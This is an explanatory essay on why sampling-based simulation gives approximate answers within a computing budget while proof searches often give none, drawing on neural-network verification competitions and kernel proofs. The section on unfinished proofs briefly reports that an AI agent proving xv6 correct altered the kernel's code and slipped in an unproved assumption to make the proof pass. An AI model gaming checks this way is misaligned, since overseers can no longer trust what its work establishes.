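# Why simulation can return an approximate answer on a fixed computing budget when a proof cannot

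## What is being checked, and what counts as an answer

Verification means establishing whether a system meets a precise statement of its requirements. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that the system behaves correctly in every case, or they can run it many times on randomly chosen cases, usually in simulation, and draw a statistical conclusion from how often it fails. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on checking autonomous systems, divides its subject in roughly this way, into sampling-based failure analysis and formal methods.

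If computing time runs out partway through a series of simulations, the completed runs still give an estimate, though with a wider margin of error than planned. A proof search stopped early often leaves nothing to report. The difference depends on what each method is used to find out.

### Systems, specifications and runs

The system is whatever is being checked, such as a program, a circuit, or a controller together with the aircraft it steers and the surrounding air. Proofs and simulations mostly work on a model of the system, a description precise enough for a computer to reason about or execute. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (Chien, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of model that works for both software and hardware. A state consists of the values of all the variables at one moment. The model specifies the states the system may start in and the steps that lead from one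 state to the next. An execution is a sequence of states linked by these steps.

The specification is the precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. In an aircraft example from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), two planes must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The survey expresses this rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, so that a program can decide whether a simulated flight obeyed it.

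A run is one execution or simulation of the system on one case, and it either passes or fails. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) points out that a finite execution must therefore be enough to decide whether the specification is met. In practice, "never" means "never within a set limit", such as the first ten minutes.

Any answer about the model, even a proof, applies to the real system only as far as the model is faithful. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, note that a proof about a program strictly requires further proofs about the processor, operating system and compiler. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that many programs that verify neural networks assume the networks compute with exact real numbers, whereas real networks round.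 A case very close to the edge of the specification can therefore fail in one arithmetic and pass in the other.

### A controller with a million scenarios

Suppose a controller steers an aircraft away from other traffic, with the 500-foot and 100-foot rule as its specification. It can face exactly one million scenarios, each a different combination of positions, speeds and headings, and each always plays out the same way. A simulator needs one second per scenario, so running all of them would take about eleven and a half days. The computing budget, meaning the total machine time available, is 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. That is enough to run 20,000 scenarios, 2% of the total. A program that searches for a proof has the same budget.

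Real problems are often harder. ACAS Xu, a standard test case for verification programs, is a set of 45 small neural networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Ladner and colleagues included it in their 2026 competition. Each network has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and because these vary continuously, no finite number of runs could test every possible input.

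An exhaustive check of a million scenarios is possible, and it would count as a proof. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* argues, against the maxim in its title, that tests do prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. It also describes how a modest number of runs can complete a proof. Suppose reasoning alone shows that the scenarios fall into groups, and that a controller that passes on one member of a group passes on all of them. One run per group is then enough, and 5,000 groups would take under an hour and a half. Runs can therefore be part of a proof, provided an argument covers any cases that were not run.

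### Three questions about safety

Someone who asks whether the controller is safe may be asking any of three questions. The universal question is whether any case violates the specification. The threshold question is whether the failure probability is below a stated limit, such as 1%. The estimation question is what the failure probability is.

The failure probability, written p, is the chance that a run drawn from a stated distribution of cases violates the specification. If all million scenarios are equally likely, p is the number of failing scenarios divided by a million. Someone has to supply the distribution to define p, although the universal question needs none. Corso and colleagues name expert knowledge and data as sources for it. If an opponent chooses the scenario, or nobody can say how often each one occurs, there is no p to estimate. Legay and Delahaye therefore restrict the statistical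 approach to purely probabilistic systems, in which chance settles every choice that the model leaves open.

The two questions have very different answers for the short C program that Chien and colleagues use as their running example. The program reads integers as input and must never reach a certain error line. It reaches that line if the first input is 1 and the second is 3, so it fails the universal test. Now suppose that each input is drawn uniformly at random from the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit integer. For almost any first input, exactly one value of the second leads straight to the error, so p is about one in 4.3 billion, far below a threshold of one in a million. Both answers are correct, and which one matters depends on where the inputs come from, since an attacker would deliberately enter 1 and 3.

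The questions also differ in strength. If no case fails, then p is zero under every distribution over those cases, so a "no" to the universal question also settles the other two. The reverse does not hold, with one exception. When all million scenarios are equally likely, p can be below one in a million only if it is zero, so asking whether p is below that threshold is the same as asking the universal question.

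A single failed random run conclusively answers the universal question in the negative, because it is a counterexample, a concrete case that violates the specification. Passing runs leave the question open until every case has passed. Sampling does much better on the threshold and estimation questions, the only two that statistical model checking addresses. This method checks a formal specification on random simulations of a model, with a stated tolerance and error probability. *Dynamic Verification of SystemC with Statistical Model Checking* (2014) lists only these two questions as the method's task.

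Deduction can reach all three. Some methods prove or refute the universal claim, and others, called probabilistic model checking, calculate p from a model in which every step has a known probability. *Dependability Analysis of Control Systems using SystemC and Statistical Model Checking* (2015) says that this calculation gives exact results, while sampling gives approximate ones but scales better and uses fewer resources.

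| Question | What deduction can return | What random runs can return |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: does any case fail? | "No", with a proof, or "yes", with a counterexample | "Yes", after one failed run; "no" only after every case has run |
| Threshold: is p below a stated limit? | An exact "yes" or "no", by calculation | "Yes" or "no", with a bounded chance of error |
| Estimation: what is p? | The exact value, by calculation | An estimate with an error margin and a bounded chance of error |

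Even a yes-or-no answer to the threshold question is somewhat vague when it comes from sampling. If p may lie arbitrarily close to the limit, no test can keep both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one low. Legay and Delahaye describe the usual remedy, an indifference region around the limit in which either verdict is acceptable. For a limit of 1%, the region might run from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the bounds on error then apply only when p lies outside it.

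### A certificate, an estimate and a timeout

A certificate is a finished proof that the specification holds for every case covered, or an object from which such a proof can be checked. For the controller, it might be a set of states with three properties. All million scenarios start in the set, every step from a state in the set stays in the set, and no state in the set has two aircraft too close together. Anyone who confirms these properties knows that no scenario can end in a violation, including those nobody simulated.

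Finding such a set may take enormous effort, but confirming it is usually much easier, and a different program can do it. McConnell and colleagues base their case for certificates on this separation, because users then don't have to trust the program that did the searching. They use "certificate" for evidence supporting either answer, but here it means only evidence that the specification holds. Software verification has adopted the practice on a large scale. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a competition in which separate checking programs examined 229,118 pieces of such evidence, some for correctness and some for violations. The checkers had five minutes of processor time for each piece of evidence that a program was correct.

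A proof method is sound if it never asserts anything false, so it never reports that the specification holds when some case fails. It is complete if it always reaches a definite yes or no, given enough time. Running all million scenarios is both sound and complete. A program that printed "unknown" for every input would be sound but useless. A faulty implementation of a sound method can still give wrong answers, so the neural-network competition includes tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. If a tool reports that one of those specifications is proved, it has made an error. Ladner and colleagues also penalize wrong answers heavily in the scoring, giving 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducting 150 for a wrong answer.

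A timeout earns zero points there, the same as "unknown". If the search on the controller stopped after 20,000 seconds, it would leave no certificate and no counterexample, and the controller could be safe in every scenario or fail in half of them. A complete verifier guarantees a definite answer only if it has enough time. Well-designed tools also time out. Ladner and colleagues report that a leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per task, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, even though the image classifiers it was checking had been trained specifically to make verification feasible. For one of the networks, the share was about 14%.

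Sampled evidence consists of the outcomes of runs drawn at random from a stated distribution of cases. If the simulator runs 20,000 scenarios picked at random, all equally likely, and 300 of them fail, the estimate of p is 300 divided by 20,000, or 1.5%. Interpreting that estimate also requires a tolerance, ε, which is the half-width of the error margin around the estimate, and an error probability, δ, which is the chance that the procedure returns a wrong statement. "Within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence" sets ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05. It means that if the procedure were repeated many times, the margin would contain the true p at least 95 times in 100.

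With 20,000 runs, the controller's estimate meets that standard. It places p between 0.5% and 2.5%, or between 5,000 and 25,000 failing scenarios out of the million. The failed runs also settle the universal question, because they show that the controller does not pass every scenario. If every run had passed, that question would still be open, since at least 980,000 scenarios would not have been run. A statistical method can also be sound in a looser sense, if it is wrong no more often than its stated error rate. Unlike a sound proof method, it can still give a wrong answer in any single use.

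Sampling is an anytime method, meaning that a user can stop it at any moment and have a usable answer, which tends to improve with more time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) describes the purpose of such methods as trading computing time for quality of results, in fields like mobile robot control where the best possible answer is out of reach or not worth the computing time. If the machine had stopped after 5,000 runs, it would still have produced an estimate for the controller, though a rougher one. A search that can end only in a certificate, a counterexample or "unknown" cannot return a rougher version of its answer if stopped early.

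The thesis to test here is that sampling meets the budget largely because it answers a weaker question, rather than simply because it is more efficient. A certificate has to account for all million scenarios, whereas an estimate within 1 percentage point can be correct while thousands of failing scenarios remain unidentified. If the thesis is right, sampling's advantage should shrink when it has to answer something closer to the universal question, such as whether p is below one in a million, and when an exact calculation competes with it on the estimation question itself. If some analytical methods give useful partial answers when they stop early, then the weakness of an interrupted proof search is a limitation of particular methods rather than a general difference between reasoning and simulation.

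## Why an unfinished proof often says nothing

The claim that the controller is safe in all one million scenarios could still be false after 999,999 passes, because the controller could fail in the last one.

### Checking scenarios in a fixed order

Suppose an engineer runs the scenarios in a fixed order, starting from number 1, and the budget runs out after 20,000 passes. Those passes do not show that few scenarios fail. In *Anytime System Level Verification via Parallel Random Exhaustive Hardware In the Loop*, Mancini, Mari and colleagues (2015) explain why by imagining an adversary who knows the order and puts the only error in the last scenario. Against such an adversary, a fixed order gives no more assurance after 20,000 runs than after one, so the share of scenarios checked measures only the work done.

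An adversary can be a reasonable model for an ordinary programming mistake. Mancini and colleagues argue that formal verification is meant to find the errors that experts' own test scenarios missed, and those errors are likely to lie where nobody thought to look. A fixed order of scenarios can also happen to correlate with the cause of a failure. If the list runs from slow encounters to fast ones, and the controller fails only at high speed, the first 20,000 runs will all pass however many of the fast scenarios fail.

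The argument applies to the estimation question too. Let N be the number of scenarios, all equally likely, k the number checked so far and f the number of failures among them. The unchecked scenarios might all pass or all fail, so the failure probability p can lie anywhere in this range:

f/N ≤ p ≤ (f + N − k)/N

The safest estimate is the midpoint of the range, which can be wrong by at most half the range's width, (N − k)/2N. Keeping that error within a tolerance ε requires k ≥ (1 − 2ε)N. For a million scenarios and a tolerance of 0.01, the engineer must check 980,000, which takes about 11.3 days, compared with 11.6 days for the full million. After 20,000 passes, p could still be anything from 0 to 98%. Choosing each scenario based on earlier results does not help if the rule for choosing is fixed, because the adversary can work through the same rule in advance.

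Sampling takes little computation because it answers a weaker question, picks scenarios at random so that no adversary can predict them, and accepts a small chance of error. Even for the weaker question, a deterministic checker, meaning one that makes no random choices, needs almost as much computation to guarantee its estimate as it would for a proof if it can only run scenarios.

### What a half-finished proof leaves behind

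A program that searches for a proof can examine the controller's rules as well as run it, so the figure of 980,000 does not apply to it. But it has its own all-or-nothing problem. Suppose the program needs a set of safe states that no step leaves as its certificate, and it has found a promising set and confirmed that 99.9% of the steps from its states stay inside. One of the remaining steps might lead out of the set and on to a violation, and all million scenarios might include that step, so the failure probability could still be anything from 0 to 100%. If a step does lead out, the program has to change the set, and properties it had already confirmed may no longer hold.

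Some methods organize the work so that stopping early still leaves a valid bound or a complete proof for some cases. With other methods, an unfinished proof may not establish any part of the theorem.

A stalled search also gives little indication of why it stalled. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had this problem in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, while using AI agents to prove the correctness of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel. One function allocates a record for a new file, and the agent could not prove that no other process would interfere with the record at a critical moment. It changed the kernel's code on one attempt to make the proof go through, and added an unproved assumption on another. The researchers caught both and eventually traced the problem to a bug in a different function, which releases such records. The proof was still difficult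 after they fixed the bug.

A search can also fail on code that has no bug. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes returning to some memory-handling code about seven years after proving it correct. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover, which searches differently, could no longer complete the proof. Ochem, an executive at a company that sells such tools, expected that repairing the proof by hand would take several days.

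### Why no general deadline exists

Engineers could budget for a proof search if they knew how long it could take, but no method can calculate such a limit for programs in general. This is because of undecidability, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever reach a given error line.

Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers "never reaches the error line", the program goes to that line, and if it answers "reaches it", the program stops without reaching it. The checker is wrong about this program in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

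A reliable deadline for the search would lead to the same contradiction. If someone could calculate from a program's text how long it takes to find any existing proof or counterexample, searching for that long would decide every case, because a program with no counterexample by then would have to be safe.

Strictly, undecidability concerns programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, and in principle a search could visit them all, but their number doubles with every extra bit of memory, a problem computer scientists call state-space explosion. Ten 32-bit integers can take about 2 × 10^96 combinations of values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Components that run at the same time make the problem worse, since eight components with ten states each have 100 million combined states. Many verification programs avoid listing states one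 by one by using a single formula to represent a large set of them, which often works very well but not always.

Neural networks can be hard to verify even when they have no loops and no memory. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification is NP-hard for such networks when they are built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists expect, though nobody has proved, that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

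Ladner and colleagues' 2026 neural-network verification competition included 100 tasks based on this connection. Each task starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit computing max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. Other units detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a verifier that could quickly decide whether any such network has a counterexample could also quickly solve the satisfiability problem for these formulas.

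When the question is whether any case fails, a "yes" for these networks needs only one failing input as evidence, while a "no" needs a certificate and is much harder to document. The class coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has short evidence. If NP and coNP differ, which is also widely believed but unproved, some safe networks have no short certificate in any format that a computer can check efficiently. Their shortest proofs would grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size. Even writing such a proof down would take too long, so a better search would not help.

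In the competition, three verifiers found counterexamples in all 50 networks built from satisfiable formulas, but proved at most one of the 50 built from unsatisfiable formulas. Four other verifiers settled all 100, so random formulas with at most 100 variables are evidently not the worst cases that hardness results describe.

### How often verifiers run out of time

The competition's main track had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks, which had from about 100 to 138 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Each task had its own time limit, averaging about 141 seconds. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved the specification in 58.8% of the tasks and found a counterexample in 35.0%. It gave one wrong answer and left 208 tasks, or 6.2%, undecided. Undecided tasks include timeouts, crashes and answers of "unknown".

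| Tasks | Parameters per network | Time limit per task | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | about 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | about 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
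| Image classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole main track | about 100 to 138 million | 141 s on average | 1,982 | 1,182 | 208 |

The number of parameters in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for the largest network, some of which allowed only a few pixels of an image to change. It left 77 of 200 tasks undecided for vision transformers (a type of image-processing network) that were about 2,000 times smaller. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. No competitor refuted any of these proofs, but the designers had already removed most of the tasks with counterexamples, so false proofs would have been hard to detect.

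The overall undecided share of 6.2% also depends heavily on which tasks the competition included, so it is not a forecast for other networks. Almost a third were sentence-classification tasks, and the winner settled all of them. Without these, the undecided share rises to about 9%. On the other hand, the designers of the CIFAR-100 tasks deliberately left out cases that a basic method could prove.

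In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the verifier PyRAT describe it as complete for ReLU networks. But in 2026 PyRAT left 81 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks undecided.

Better methods can solve problems that used to time out, even though the hardness results still hold. The original attempts to verify the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 tasks based on those networks in less than two minutes each.

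### Searches that end early

A search often ends quickly if the system is faulty. Ladner and colleagues describe a deliberately basic verifier, SuperSimple, that first looks for counterexamples by repeatedly adjusting an input to bring it closer to a violation. If this fails, it attempts one fairly simple proof. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. It also gave 14 wrong answers. A search that takes little computation can therefore catch many faults, while timeouts affect safe systems more.

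A proof can also be very short if it uses the system's structure. Suppose that in every scenario the other aircraft flies level, the controlled aircraft starts at least 100 feet above it, and the controller never orders a descent. The vertical distance then never falls below 100 feet, so the specification holds in all million scenarios and in any others that meet the same conditions. Proving this requires no simulation. This is consistent with the adversary argument, which assumes that the checker knows nothing about how the controller works.

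Kaashoek and Zeldovich used similar reasoning on xv6. When the kernel loads a program, it reserves memory up to an address given in the program's file, and a malicious file might give a very high one. The kernel would crash if it tried to reserve the topmost part of the address range, which is already in use, but it would run out of physical memory before getting that far. This rules out the crash for every possible file, though there are far too many files to test.

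### What AI-written proofs change

Testing software remained far more common than proving it correct, largely because people had to write the proofs by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) identifies this labor as the main obstacle to wider use of proofs. AI agents now do much of this work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof covers 6,657 lines of kernel code and runs to about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 lines of proof for each line of code. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. The researchers planned the proof in detail and helped design its intermediate steps, but they did not have to inspect the finished text because a program called Rocq checked it.

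Other large projects have moved just as fast. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), AI agents working in parallel took six weeks to transfer a verified compiler for the C programming language from Rocq to Lean, another proof checker. AI agents can also write verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in the neural-network competition, took two months to build with the coding agent Claude Code. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 tasks with no wrong answers.

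The search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of one that nobody could have scheduled. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, and their unfinished attempts left open whether it was true. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof on 20 November 2026. The proof, which Alpöge found with the company's Claude model, is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organization that develops Lean confirmed it the next day.

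Some proof searches that would once have timed out now finish within a realistic budget and produce a certificate. But AI systems are programs too, so the results on undecidability and hardness apply to them, and nobody can guarantee in advance that a particular search will finish. If the xv6 project had stopped after 90 days, it would have left some corrected bugs and many proved statements about parts of the kernel, but no theorem about the whole kernel.

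AI-written proofs also depend on a correct specification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that companies hope to verify software in hours or days instead of years, but that someone must first define how the software should behave. *CompCert4Lean* warns that Lean can also accept a valid proof of a mistranslated statement, which leaves the original unproved.

Even a correct theorem may leave out something that users take for granted. According to the main theorem about xv6, if a user types "echo hello world", the system may respond only with "hello world" or one of several permitted errors. The theorem does not require any response, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that it is easy to rule out such a kernel by running xv6 in an emulator and typing the command.

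## Analytical methods that do return a partial answer

A proof search that stops early can still be useful if its goal is a number instead of a yes or no. Analytical methods, which reason from a system's rules rather than running random cases, can often prove a bound such as "at most 40% of scenarios fail" and tighten it for as long as the budget lasts. Such a bound is certain, whereas a statistical estimate has some chance of being wrong. But the bound may be loose, or even vacuous, meaning true but uninformative. An example is "the failure probability is at most 1", which is true of any system and requires no computation.

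### Passing a range through a neural network

Interval bound propagation takes less computation than most ways of proving something about a neural network. It starts with a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range for each unit that contains every value the unit could take.

Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, which lies between −2 and 2. It has two ReLU units, a and b, and an output, y:

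a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − b

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.25. The network meets it, because y is 0 when x is negative, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for every larger x.

An interval proof of this starts with x between −2 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1. The upper bound on y is the largest a minus the smallest b, which is 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is true, but it is twice the real maximum and too loose to prove the specification. It is loose because the method treats a and b as separate ranges, even though both depend on the same x. In fact, a is 2 only when x is 2, and b is 0 only when x is 1 or less, so the two cannot happen together.

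Linear bound propagation keeps some of this information by bounding each unit between straight lines in x. Over the whole range, a is never above (x + 2)/2 and b is never below (x − 1)/2. So y is at most (x + 2)/2 − (x − 1)/2, which is 1.5 because x cancels out. This bound is closer to the true maximum but still not close enough, because a straight line cannot match the bend in a ReLU unit.

Even in a very small network, a bound can be too loose for a proof to succeed. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that is correct throughout a region if the difference between two scores stays below zero. The true maximum of that difference is −0.3, so the classifier is correct, but the interval bound is 0.6, which is too high to prove it.

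In deep networks, the looseness of interval bounds compounds from layer to layer. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyzes layers that only rotate or reflect their inputs and so never stretch them. Fitting a new box around the rotated box at every layer multiplies its width by about √(2n/π), where n is the number of units per layer. With 100 units, the width grows by a factor of about 8 per layer, so after ten layers the box is about a billion times its original width, although one about 8 times the original width would have been enough. Engineers can train a network to keep its interval bounds tight, but Mao and colleagues find that this tends to make it less accurate.

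The computing time, however, is easy to predict. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), interval bounds for a whole network take as much computation as four ordinary evaluations. Linear bounds take more, roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the general rule that, with a fixed number of passes through the network, computing time grows in proportion to the number of weights, and the result is always sound but may be loose. An engineer can therefore choose a method that fits the budget without knowing whether its bound will be useful.

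According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), methods that bound a network's output by passing whole sets of inputs through it have not been scaled to pretrained transformers, the type of network behind language models. The paper instead proves narrower statements about a transformer's attention, for example that the parts of a text with the most attention weight stay the same for all inputs close to a given one.

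### Splitting the problem into pieces

Branch and bound tightens a loose bound by dividing the problem into smaller cases and bounding each one separately. The overall bound is the worst of the separate bounds. In the two-unit network, cutting the range of x into equal pieces and applying interval bounds to each piece gives these results:

| Number of pieces | Proved upper limit on y | Share of inputs not yet proved safe |
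|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 25% |
| 8 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0% |

The analysis can stop at any row and still give a valid result, and sixteen pieces complete the proof. The last column also gives an upper limit on the failure probability, p. If all values of x are equally likely, p is at most 25% after four pieces, because the proof already covers the other 75% of inputs. By the same reasoning, if a search proved the aircraft controller safe on groups of scenarios totaling 600,000 of the million before running out of time, p would be at most 40%. Checking scenarios one at a time gives the same kind of bound, but a proof about a group can cover thousands of them at once.

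Progress is uneven, though. The limit on y stays at 2 through the first two rounds of splitting, and the undecided share stays at 25% in the third. Someone watching only one of these numbers might think the search had stalled.

Combining splits with linear bounds is much quicker here. After one split at x = 0, y is 0 on the negative side. On the positive side, a equals x and b is at least x − 1, so y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1, the exact maximum. Verifiers often split on the units instead of the inputs, treating "this ReLU is on" and "this ReLU is off" as separate cases. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how the splitting continues until the verifier proves every case or finds a counterexample.

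Running a network on a single input gives a lower bound on its maximum output. The two-unit network gives y = 1 at x = 2, so its maximum is at least 1, and with eight pieces it must lie between 1 and 1.5. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a verifier that calculates lower and upper limits on a network's worst-case safety margin, which is positive if the network meets its specification and negative if it does not. Linear bounds supply the lower limit. For the upper limit, the verifier solves an optimization problem that represents each ReLU unit exactly, so any solution is an actual input with the margin the network has there. A positive lower limit proves that the network is safe, and a negative upper limit comes with a counterexample. Otherwise the search continues until the gap between the limits is smaller than a width set in advance.

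The search may take far too long to finish. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the tree of cases grows exponentially. If 40 ReLU units can each be on or off, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. A good verifier rules out most of them in large batches, but how many depends on the network.

Programs that time out in the neural-network verification competition may still have computed a partial answer. Ladner and colleagues describe the winning program, α,β-CROWN, as a combination of linear bounds and branch and bound. When such a search runs out of time, it has normally found a valid bound, but one too loose to settle the question. The competition gives points only for determining whether the specification holds, so a bound that falls slightly short scores zero, the same as a crash.

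An unfinished analysis can still give a partial answer if an engineer asks how much change to an image a classifier tolerates, rather than whether it tolerates a given amount. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a search of this kind with a time budget. Each proof that the classifier withstands a certain amount of change raises the lower limit on the answer, and each counterexample reduces the upper limit. Whenever time runs out, the true answer lies between the two limits, but the search is guaranteed to reach a particular precision only if it finishes within the budget.

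### Bounding a probability from both sides

Value iteration bounds p itself in a model where every step has a known probability. Suppose that each second of a very long flight has a 0.01% chance of a violation, a 0.01% chance of a safe landing, and a 99.98% chance of carrying on as before. Since a violation and a safe landing are equally likely, p is exactly 50%.

For a model with many states, nobody can read off the answer like this. The standard method starts by assigning a value of 1 to states where a violation has occurred and 0 to all others. In each round, it replaces the value of every undecided state with the average of the values of its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If the model leaves some choices open, such as what another pilot does, the method uses the choice that gives the highest value. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence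 Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that the value after i rounds is the highest possible chance of reaching a violation within i steps. This value never falls from one round to the next, and it never exceeds the true probability.

A natural but faulty rule is to stop when the values hardly change from one round to the next. In the flight example, the first round raises the value from 0 to 0.01%. A program set to stop once the change falls below 0.1% would then report a failure probability of 0.01%, when the correct figure is 50%. Small changes can mean either that the calculation is nearly finished or that it is moving slowly. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), no sound stopping rule was known until a few years earlier, and all model-checking programs relied on best-effort rules without a guarantee.

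The solution is to run a second calculation from above, in which undecided states start at 1. The true probability always lies between the two values, even if the calculations stop early, and the gap between the values shows how far they are from converging. In the flight example, the two values are 31.6% and 68.4% after 5,000 rounds, and 49.1% and 50.9% after 20,000.

In the upper calculation, a state that can only loop back to itself would keep its starting value of 1 forever, even if no violation could ever happen there. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore identifies the states where the result is already certain and fixes their values at 0 or 1 before the calculation starts. Its method is for models in which engineers know each probability only to within a range, and it assumes the least favorable value in that range.

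Newer variants can be much faster. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) calculates a lower limit in the usual way, uses it to guess an upper limit, and then proves that the guess is right. In the flight example, one more round turns a guess of 51% into 0.01% + 99.98% × 51%, or 50.9998%. The value went down, so 51% is a valid upper limit. A guess of 49% would have gone up and failed the test.

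Another variant, sound value iteration, uses the chance that the process is still undecided after a number of steps. In the flight example this chance is 99.98% after one step, and the odds at the next step are the same. Summing the series gives 0.01% / (100% − 99.98%), or 50%, after one round. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives a similar example in which the ordinary two-sided method takes 682 rounds to reach a precision of one in a million and this variant takes one. The time needed for a given precision depends heavily on both the model and the method.

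### Safety for a limited number of steps

Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, gives a partial answer about time. It asks whether any execution can violate the specification within k steps. The program writes out k copies of the rules that lead from one state to the next and joins them into a single logical formula:

start(s₀) and step(s₀, s₁) and … and step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (bad(s₀) or … or bad(sₖ))

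Here s₀ to sₖ are the successive states. If some choice of states makes the formula true, those states are a counterexample. If no choice does, the system is safe for k steps from every possible starting state, and the program increases k and tries again.

Bounded checking is good at finding rare errors. In Chien and colleagues' short C program, almost any first input has just one second input that leads straight to the error line, so random 32-bit inputs would reach that line only about once in 4.3 billion runs. A bounded check that covers two inputs searches for such a pair directly.

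Suppose the aircraft controller makes one decision per second, and its specification covers ten minutes, or 600 steps. If the budget runs out during step 121, the proof for the first 120 steps remains valid and covers all million scenarios. Reaching step 600 would complete a certificate. But the partial result places no limit on p, because every scenario could still violate the specification at step 121. It also gives little idea of when the proof might be finished, since each extra step makes the formula longer and may make it far harder to solve.

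Two-sided value iteration gives a similar result. If the lower value is exactly zero after k rounds, no violation is possible within k steps, though the upper value may still be close to 1.

### Proving how accurate a network is

Research on compact proofs provides the clearest measurements of how much a smaller computing budget weakens a guarantee. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a neural network using less computation than running the network on every input. If each wrong answer counts as a failure, that minimum also sets an upper limit on p.

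Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough to check them all, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average. The researchers found that each network gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight to its output. They used this to write 102 kinds of proof that give a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The proofs varied in length, measured by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

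| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat smaller numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Grouped, with a crude bound on one approximation | 2 million | 0.0003% |

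The 34-million-operation proof uses about four million times less computation than running every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on the way these networks average over their inputs, which ensures that a network that is right on certain simpler sequences is also right on a longer mixture of the same numbers. Proofs that use fewer than 34 million operations cannot check each combination of three numbers. Instead, they treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume that the most harmful member of the group is always present. If the network might fail in that case, they count the whole group as wrong.

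The last proof in the table guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, so it is effectively vacuous. It takes about as many operations as the proof that guarantees 70.2%. Proofs requiring similar amounts of work therefore guaranteed anywhere from almost nothing to 70% for networks with nearly perfect accuracy, depending on how well the proofs used the networks' structure.

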